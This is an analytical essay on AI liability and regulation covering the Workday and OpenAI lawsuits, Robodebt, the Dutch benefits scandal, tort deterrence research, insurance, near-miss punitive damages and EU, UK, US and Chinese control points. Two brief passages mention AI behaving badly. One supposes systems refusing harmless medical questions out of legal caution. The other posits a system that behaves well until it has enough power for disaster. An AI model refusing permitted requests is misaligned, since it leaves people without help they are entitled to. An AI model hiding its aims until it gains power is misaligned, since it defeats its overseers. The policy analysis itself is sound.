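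Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies hiring software, in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful job applications through its platform. In 2024 the judge accepted that a company supplying such software could be liable as the legal "agent" of the employers that used it. An applicant can then bring one claim against the supplier instead of a hundred against employers. Workday told the court that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue, though that number does not show how many the software itself decided.

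Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). California sued in November. The October complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Causation is likely to be a central dispute in any suicide case, because the person may have had other reasons for despair. A claim that the company misled the public about safety may be easier to prove, because the state can rely on the company's statements without showing why each user was harmed.

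### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A private claimant needs a loss large enough to be worth a lawsuit. Two government scandals, Australia's Robodebt scheme and one at the Dutch tax office, show what can happen when hundreds of thousands of people each have a modest legal claim, or when the most serious harm is hard to put into money. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and the Dutch tax office used a risk-scoring model to select claims for officials to check, so neither involved anything like a modern AI agent.

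| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | About 433,000 | About 40,000 parents recognised as victims by 2025 |
| Duration | 2015 to 2019 | Roughly 2005 to 2019 |
| Repayment and compensation | About A$751 million in refunds, A$112 million in a 2020 settlement and A$475 million in one agreed in 2025 | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent, or about €1.2 billion in total |

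Robodebt took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The program would assume they earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing, and produce a debt. People then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old.

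Individual correction worked for some people. From 2017 a tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against these decisions, so no higher court made a ruling binding on the whole scheme. The government cancelled the debts of the few who complained and continued to send notices to everyone else. It stopped relying on averaging only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court.

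People who paid debts under Australia's Robodebt scheme lost about A$2,000 on average, which is too little for most people to hire a lawyer over. The 2020 settlement gave them an average of less than A$300 each on top of refunds. The larger settlement came in September 2025, ten years after the scheme began and two years after a royal commission had revealed more about what officials knew. Refunds could not repair all of the harm. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

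Dutch officials applied childcare benefits law so strictly that a parent who received €10,000 a year and failed to prove a €200 payment could have to repay the full amount. The tax office also used nationality in its risk scoring. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of more than 200 families, but the government did not resign over the childcare benefits scandal until January 2021, and parents were still waiting for full compensation years later.

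Some parents lost their homes or their marriages. Between 2015 and 2021 the authorities placed more than 1,600 children of affected parents in care. Statistics Netherlands, which counted the placements, did not find that affected families lost their children more often than otherwise similar families, so it is unclear how many of the placements the scandal caused. A parent who believes the scandal led to their child's removal would find that very hard to prove in court.

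The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021. Because a public body paid and the money went back to the state, the fine probably had little effect beyond the bad publicity.

Both governments could afford to pay, and everyone knew whom to sue. Redress was delayed because many separate claims were hard to prove and officials defended the schemes after repeated warnings. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the averaging used in Robodebt was not lawful without a change in legislation. An independent reviewer who saw this advice and had the power to refuse authorisation could have stopped the scheme before any notices were sent.

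### Whether liability changes conduct

The economic argument for liability assumes that the threat of damages makes people more careful. Research on tort law, the part of civil law that covers these claims, mostly supports this assumption, although none of the studies below concerns AI.

*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, 2004) compared US states between 1970 and 1998, some of which had introduced "no-fault" laws. Under these laws, drivers' own insurers pay for many injuries and drivers face fewer lawsuits. The study estimates that the laws raised road deaths by about 6%, even though drivers already have a strong reason to avoid crashes because they could die in them. A software company does not share that danger with its users, so liability could matter more to it.

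In *First Do No Harm?* (2008), Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod studied millions of American births from 1989 to 2001. Complications of labour became more common when states capped damages for pain and suffering, but less common when states stopped making one defendant pay for the share of harm caused by others, which left each doctor more clearly responsible for their own mistakes. How the law divides responsibility can therefore matter as much as the amount of money at stake. This is relevant when an AI agent has a developer, a deployer and several suppliers.

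Liability can also change conduct without making anyone safer. In *Defensive Medicine*, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied the US military, whose active-duty members could not sue over care in military hospitals. Treating patients who could not sue cost about 5% less, with no measurable harm to their health. Some of the extra care that other patients received was probably meant to protect doctors from lawsuits. An AI company might similarly respond to lawsuits by lengthening its disclaimers or making its systems refuse harmless medical questions.

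Firms also take less care when they can escape liability. A 1998 US Supreme Court decision made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Pat Akey and Ian Appel, 2021) found that the affected subsidiaries increased their toxic emissions by 5–9%, mainly because they spent less on reducing pollution. A developer that put its riskiest agent in a small subsidiary could similarly weaken its own incentive to prevent harm.

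### Harm larger than the firm can pay

If a company with $10 million causes $1 billion of harm, victims can recover at most 1% of their losses from it. Compulsory insurance is the usual answer, though it encourages care only if careless firms pay higher premiums.

Texas tried something similar with oil and gas producers, some of which had gone bankrupt and left the state to clean up their wells. From 2001 it required producers to post a bond, a financial guarantee that they would meet their obligations. Judson Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that about 6% of producers, mainly small firms with poor environmental records, left the industry almost immediately. Pollution fell sharply, and larger firms took over many of the wells.

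Insurance can make people less careful. Cohen and Dehejia found that road deaths rose as more drivers became insured. This is a reason to have an insured firm bear part of each loss and to let its insurer inspect it.

A bigger problem is that insurers may refuse to sell cover for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Some specialist insurers, however, now sell policies for losses from faulty AI. Insurers set prices from past claims, but so far there have been few claims involving AI agents and none for an AI catastrophe.

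If the law requires insurance that nobody sells, it bans the activity. If only a few insurers sell it, they decide which systems can operate, so compulsory insurance becomes a form of prior authorisation by private companies. Insurers have their own money at risk, which gives them a better incentive than an auditor's fee would. But an insurer worries only about harm it might have to pay for. If a policy covers up to $100 million, the insurer has no financial reason to distinguish a $100 million disaster from a $100 billion one.

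One alternative is a pooled fund. Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI* describes a model in which deployers of certain high-risk systems must carry insurance or pay into a fund for victims, somewhat like New Zealand's no-fault accident scheme. Victims would get money faster because they would not have to prove who was to blame. However, careful firms would subsidise careless ones unless contributions depended on each firm's record. The US nuclear industry combines insurance with pooled contributions. Each large reactor has $500 million of private insurance, and if damages from an accident exceed that amount, every reactor operator has to contribute. The law limits the industry's liability to the combined total of about $16 billion, so the public or the victims would bear any further losses.

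### Punitive damages after near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes an accident that could easily have been far worse. Developers would then pay for risking a catastrophe before one happens. Weil also supports strict liability for some AI harms, and compulsory insurance with required coverage that increases with a system's dangerous abilities.

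Suppose a developer worth $10 billion releases an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 million, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $10,000. It has no financial reason to care about the other $990,000. Now suppose that the same flaw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a much smaller accident, in which the agent shuts down a hospital's computers and does $2 million of harm. Punitive damages are the missing expected cost divided by the chance of the smaller accident:

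$990,000 ÷ 0.001 = $990 million

A developer that expects to pay $990 million in one case out of a thousand has $990,000 added to its expected costs, which equals the amount that ordinary damages leave out. The developer can also afford the $990 million payment.

The proposal depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. If the chance of the smaller accident were one in 50,000, punitive damages would have to be $49.5 billion, which the developer could not pay. In this example, near misses have to be about 100 times as likely as the catastrophe. That ratio may be reasonable for a flaw that makes agents disable computer systems, since they could disable many small ones before a vital one. The ratio is less plausible for a system that behaves well until it has enough power to cause a disaster.

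Courts would also need to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. If the true probability in the example were one in 100,000, the correct award would be about $9.9 billion instead of $990 million. A jury would hear experts on both sides and have no data to help it choose between them. Weil can reply that regulators must make the same estimate when deciding whether to approve the system, and that ignoring the risk amounts to setting it at zero. This is a persuasive argument for some extra damages, but a much less persuasive one for any particular figure.

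American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, but the award in the example is 495 times the hospital's loss. In 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. The damages Weil proposes are for harm that has not happened, so even a statute that authorised them would face a constitutional challenge.

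A developer that might owe $990 million for a near miss has a strong reason to hide it. It could pay the hospital $20 million, ten times the hospital's loss, to stay silent and still save $970 million. A legal duty to report such accidents would help only if the penalty for hiding one were large enough to make concealment unprofitable. If concealment had a 10% chance of discovery, the developer would have to owe more than $9.7 billion in total when caught, which is nearly everything it owns.

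## Why regulators choose different control points

In 1983 Shavell suggested that societies choose between liability and regulation fairly rationally. Activities that threaten health or the environment attract a lot of regulation, and they usually have features that justify it, such as victims who are unlikely to sue. AI offers a test of this idea, because regulators in different fields have put their main control at very different points. Most entries in the table are judgements about a typical case.

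| Setting | Severity | Can it be undone? | Time before the act | Tracing harm | Ability to pay | Who knows more about the risk | Main control point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical software | Up to death | Often not | Minutes to days | Hard, as the patient was already ill | Usually good, with insurance | The maker | FDA permission before sale |
| Driverless cars | Up to death | Often not | Under a second | Easy | Usually good | The company | Staged permits in California |
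| Securities orders | Large financial losses | Partly | Milliseconds | Easy | Good, except after a huge error | The broker | Automatic limits on each order |
| Police face recognition | Wrongful arrest, loss of privacy | Partly | Days for an operation, seconds for a match | Easy after an arrest, hard for others scanned | Good | The police | Approval of each live use by a judge or independent authority in the EU |
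| Public benefits | Debt, eviction | Payments yes, consequences often not | Days or weeks | Hard | Good | The agency | The agency's or provider's own check, then appeals |
| Hiring | Lost jobs and income | Rarely | Days or weeks | Very hard | Usually good | The software's provider | The provider's own check in the EU |
| General-purpose models | Trivial to catastrophic | Not once people have downloaded the model | Months before release, seconds for an answer | Often hard | Poor for a catastrophe | The developer, but incompletely | The developer's own tests and reports |

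### Where the economic predictions hold

The predictions fit medical software and live face recognition well. A patient whose cancer the software missed may never learn of the mistake, so the threat of a lawsuit is weak, and the harm is often permanent. With live face recognition, most people who walk past the cameras will never know enough to sue, and one approval can cover thousands of faces, so approval costs little per person.

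Brokers can pay for ordinary mistakes, which favours liability, but Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Automatic limits are a sensible choice because a computer can compare an order with a limit with almost none of the cost and delay that are the usual objection to prior checks.

Shavell's determinants favour liability for driverless cars, because crashes are easy to trace and most of the companies can pay. California still requires permits, which make sense mainly because death is irreversible, a consideration his determinants don't include.

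### Where they fail

Public benefits are the hardest case to explain, because the conditions that favour prior authorisation are present but approval by an outsider is rare. A wrong decision can do grave harm, victims seldom sue, and an agency usually has days or weeks before a decision takes effect, so it cannot cite urgency as a reason to skip approval. The EU lets most providers of benefits software assess their own compliance, and US agencies largely supervise their own systems. Canada requires a cabinet committee's approval only at the highest of its four risk levels.

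A government's ability to pay damages is also a misleading guide to whether liability will deter harm, because the money comes from taxes and the officials who chose the system lose nothing. Shavell's model has a firm that causes harm and a state that regulates it, but with public benefits the state both causes the harm and regulates it.

Hiring poses a milder version of the same problem, since an applicant who never hears about a low score cannot challenge it. Even so, the provider checks its own software. For general-purpose models, a catastrophe could cost far more than any developer owns, which favours prior approval, but neither the EU nor California requires it. One possible defence of this choice is that approval achieves little until someone has a good test for the risk.

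The predictions also do not fully explain why governments regulate the same technology differently when its risks are similar. Police in London can use live face recognition without outside approval, while police in the EU generally need permission from a judge or an independent authority. California requires a permit for a driverless car that may need no federal approval.

### The European Commission's reasons

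The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) compared five options for the AI Act. The costs in the table are its maximum estimates for 2025.

| Option | Cost of compliance | Cost of verification |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary label | €0–3 billion | None |
| Separate rules for each sector | No estimate | No estimate |
| Binding rules for high-risk AI | €100–500 million | About €100 million |
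| The same rules, plus voluntary codes for other AI (chosen) | €100–500 million, or up to €3 billion if everyone joins a code | Slightly over €100 million |
| Binding rules for all AI | About €3 billion | €1–3 billion |

The Commission considered enforcing the rules only before release or only afterwards, but chose to do both. This was partly because opaque software can break the law without the affected person noticing, and a breach is hard to prove even when someone does notice. Economists describe the same problem as a low chance of a lawsuit. In the Commission's consultation, 62% of respondents favoured the combination and 3% favoured later supervision alone.

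The Commission left providers of most high-risk AI systems to check their own compliance. It explained that the field was changing quickly and that expertise in auditing AI was only starting to develop. It kept outside assessment where product safety law already required it, to avoid disrupting that system.

Severity therefore only partly explains the choice of control point. Recital 52 of the Act, as reproduced by SpringLex, bases the high-risk list on the severity and probability of harm, and Recital 57 explains that hiring systems can affect careers and livelihoods. But whether an outsider checks the system depends much more on whether an older law already required an outside check.

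The European Commission rejected a complete ban on live face recognition in public places and a ban on AI that allocates social security benefits. It also rejected a separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights, because organisations would normally have to assess data protection risks anyway. The final Act nevertheless requires some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights.

The Commission estimated that the duties on data, documentation and information would cost a provider at most about €10,000 per system, or €6,000–7,000 excluding work that a good company would do anyway. It assumed that an average system costs €170,000 to develop. The total depends heavily on the share of systems that are high-risk, which the Commission put at 5–15%. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, disputed this low share in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* and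 asked for a substitute assessment.

Later evidence supports Voss's point. When the German institute appliedAI classified 106 systems, it judged 18% to be high-risk and could not decide about another 40%. If all of these counted as high-risk, the Commission's method would give a maximum cost of about €1.7 billion instead of €500 million. According to the European Parliament's research service in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission conceded in 2025 that several of its compliance cost estimates might be too low.

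### Reasons given in London, Washington and Beijing

The UK government (2023) chose to rely on existing regulators, guided by shared principles and supported by a central team. It expected this to burden businesses much less than a new AI regulator with new legal requirements would. In a white paper published at about the same time, ministers argued that rigid legislation could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to new technology. That argument is reasonable for finance, where regulators already authorise firms, but weaker for hiring, because no UK regulator authorises recruitment software.

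US presidential statements put more weight on international competition. In January 2025 President Trump made it national policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. In a December order, he argued that AI companies had to be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation, and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. These statements do not reliably predict what the government does when it sees a specific danger. In June 2026 the president disclaimed mandatory licensing, and ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models.

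The Cyberspace Administration of China said its 2023 rules on generative AI were meant to promote healthy development and prevent harms including false information, misuse of personal data, weak data security and discrimination. But the rules require a security assessment and filing only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise the public. An AI system that reads medical scans could cause a death without meeting that test, so the regulator probably gave control of information more weight than physical safety when it chose which services to cover.

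The Chinese regulator also made concessions to industry. Its April 2023 draft would have required an assessment for every generative AI service offered to the public. The final rules narrowed this requirement and exempted research and internal use.

### Older laws and missing assessors

Laws that predate AI explain the differences in the table better than economics does. Before AI arrived, the FDA already reviewed medical devices, judges issued warrants, and the SEC regulated brokers. American states license drivers while the federal government sets standards for vehicles, which helps explain why a driverless car needs a state permit but often no federal one. No American agency approved interview questions in advance, and none started to when software took over part of the interviewing. No earlier regime covered general-purpose models, and lawmakers mostly required testing and reporting.

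China's test for influence on public opinion comes from its 2018 rules for online services. The EU moved further towards sector law in 2026, when it transferred most of the requirements for AI in machinery from the AI Act to its machinery regulation. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives overlap between the two laws as the reason.

However, inherited law does not explain why legislators chose the original rules. They may have required approval for medical devices for the reasons Shavell gives. If so, the economic theory accounts for the original rules, which regulators now apply to AI out of habit.

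A shortage of standards and authorities explains the EU's delay. In 2021 the European Commission expected a large set of technical standards within three to four years. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the standards bodies missed their deadline in autumn 2025, and that only 8 of 27 member states had fully designated their authorities by March 2026. The Commission cited both problems when it proposed the postponement. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that members adopted the postponement by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

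A shortage of assessors is a less convincing reason to let providers check themselves indefinitely. The Commission's 2021 figures imply between 19,000 and 57,000 high-risk systems a year, and it expected an outside review of one system's documents to take one to two and a half days. At 200 working days a year, about 100 to 700 people could do all these reviews, not counting audits of the companies' quality management, and the EU could train that many. But such a short review would cover little more than paperwork, and testing a benefits system on real cases might take ten times as long.

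The rules also partly cause the shortage. Because the Act limits outside assessment of listed uses to biometrics, assessors have little reason to learn about hiring or benefits.

### Lobbying, competition and scandal

The 2026 amendments allow a rough test of lobbying's influence, because *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists what different groups wanted. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, asked for fixed starting dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, while the Commission had proposed dates that depended on when standards were ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Council and Parliament rejected the Commission's mechanism, and the final law contains the dates CCIA Europe wanted. Business groups also asked for sector law to govern AI in products it already covered, and machinery makers got this.

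Other requests failed. Telecoms companies supported ending registration for systems that providers had judged not to be high-risk, but lawmakers kept it after civil society groups and data protection authorities objected. CCIA Europe wanted existing systems to have a year's grace before they had to start marking AI-generated content, but the final law allows four months. Even the companies' successes are weak evidence of influence, because the two starting dates were already the latest possible under the Commission's proposal.

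Competitiveness was an openly stated motive for the amendments. The Commission estimated that its proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year, more than half of it from relaxing a duty to make staff literate in AI. It did no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, but the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls them substantive. Fear of falling behind can explain why a country lightens its rules, but not which control it chooses to relax. China competes at least as hard as Europe but requires more clearance before release.

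A public scandal can lead to new rules very quickly when lawmakers can easily define the wrong. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal contained no ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. Around the start of 2026, users of the chatbot Grok made large numbers of such images of real women, and a ban was law by July. The Dutch benefits scandal had less effect on control points. The Dutch government resigned three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, but the proposal still let providers of benefits software check their own products. Outside approval is harder to introduce than a ban, which lawmakers can write in a paragraph, because it needs tests and people to run them.

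### Licensing and free speech in the United States

Since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), US courts have presumed that prior restraints are unconstitutional. A prior restraint is an official order or licence requirement that stops speech before it happens. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a state that licensed films had to decide quickly, justify any refusal and give the distributor prompt access to a court. In 1999 an appeals panel in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* treated export licences for encryption code as a prior restraint, but the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding.

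Courts have not settled how far free-speech protection covers AI models. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. A licence based on whether a model could break into a power grid would be easier to defend than one based on its political answers. China's content checks would almost certainly be unconstitutional in the United States.

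The free speech presumption explains well why American licensing proposals concentrate on dangerous abilities, but it only partly explains why so few have passed. The EU has no equivalent presumption, yet it does not require approval for general-purpose models either. Free speech also does not explain the treatment of benefits software, because wrongly stopping someone's payments is not a form of expression.

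### Whether safety and innovation conflict

Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (2026), argues that lawmakers do not have to choose between safety and innovation. The article compares the AI Act with an American proposal to block state AI regulation for ten years, which the House passed in May 2025 and the Senate removed by 99 to 1. Herbosch thinks both would fail by their own standards.

The AI Act has separate requirements for accuracy, explanation and human oversight. A court in a negligence case would weigh them together, and might accept less explanation from a very accurate system. The Act also leaves out many systems that can do similar harm, because their uses are not on its list. The proposed freeze would have left companies unsure how much care courts would require. Herbosch prefers narrow duties built on existing law, above all a duty to document how a system performs, because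 they cost little and help victims and regulators.

The argument for requiring documentation is strong where records would otherwise be missing, because good records help an injured person prove a claim and a careful company defend itself. But in the Commission's 2021 figures, documentation and information make up about three-quarters of the AI Act's basic compliance cost of €10,780 per system, although even that is a small share of an average system's development cost.

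Herbosch also tests the argument on liability and discrimination law, which mostly operate after harm. Approving a cancer-detection tool is different, because a longer trial finds more faults but also delays patients' access to a good tool. More documentation doesn't remove that trade-off. Herbosch calls the ideal regime "Pareto optimal", meaning that any further gain for one side would leave another worse off. Lawmakers can therefore avoid the trade-off only until they have adopted every measure that helps one side without hurting another.

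### When one control can replace another

Two controls are substitutes if either could catch the same error. Suppose a test before release and a human reviewer would each stop 80 of every 100 wrongful benefit refusals, independently of each other. Adding the second control to the first would stop only 16 more, so an agency that has one has less reason to pay for the other.

Controls reinforce each other if each needs the other to work. For example, a claimant may need both a record of the decision and a lawyer willing to take the case. If a claimant has a 50% chance of getting each, and the chances are independent, 25% of claimants get both. Raising one of these chances to 90% increases that share by 20 percentage points, to 45%. Raising both increases it by 56 points, to 81%, which is more than the two separate gains combined.

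Monitoring an AI system is useful only if someone can act on the results, such as by suspending the system. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a duty to apply tribunal rulings to everyone affected could have helped hundreds of thousands of people, whereas more hearings would have helped only those who appealed.

### Approval as a defence in court

If approval protected a company from lawsuits, it would replace liability instead of adding to it. The AI Act offers no such protection, and Herbosch points out that a company can comply with it and still be liable under stricter national law. In the US, meeting a federal car safety standard also does not by itself exempt a manufacturer from liability.

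In the United States, whether people can sue under state law over a medical device's safety depends on how closely the FDA reviewed the device. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks most such claims. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had let claims proceed over a device that the FDA cleared through the less demanding 510(k) route, which most AI devices take.

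Two American bills would give AI developers legal protection. California's SB 813, as Herbosch describes it, would let them offer a safety certificate as evidence of reasonable care. The federal RISE Act would give developers that meet transparency and documentation requirements immunity when professionals such as doctors use their models. SB 813 is easier to defend, because an injured person could still try to prove that the developer was careless. Under the RISE Act, a developer could gain immunity without anyone outside the company testing the model's safety.

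Full immunity also weakens the incentive to fix faults that appear after approval. Suppose a company discovers that its scan reader misreads images from one type of scanner. Fixing the fault would cost £200,000 and prevent £1 million of harm. A company that expects to pay for the harm will fix it, but one with immunity saves money by waiting until the regulator finds out. Lawsuits can also uncover evidence that regulators lack, as when the plaintiffs' expert in the Tesla case recovered crash data.

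Shielding a company from liability is most defensible when a regulator has examined the particular risk, the company has disclosed everything it knew, and the system has not changed in a relevant way since. Even then, injured people need another source of compensation. In 1986, the United States restricted lawsuits against childhood vaccine manufacturers and created a compensation fund, which is now financed by a tax on each dose.

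Few AI systems would meet these conditions today. A provider that certifies its own hiring software should not be shielded from liability, because it would be granting itself immunity.
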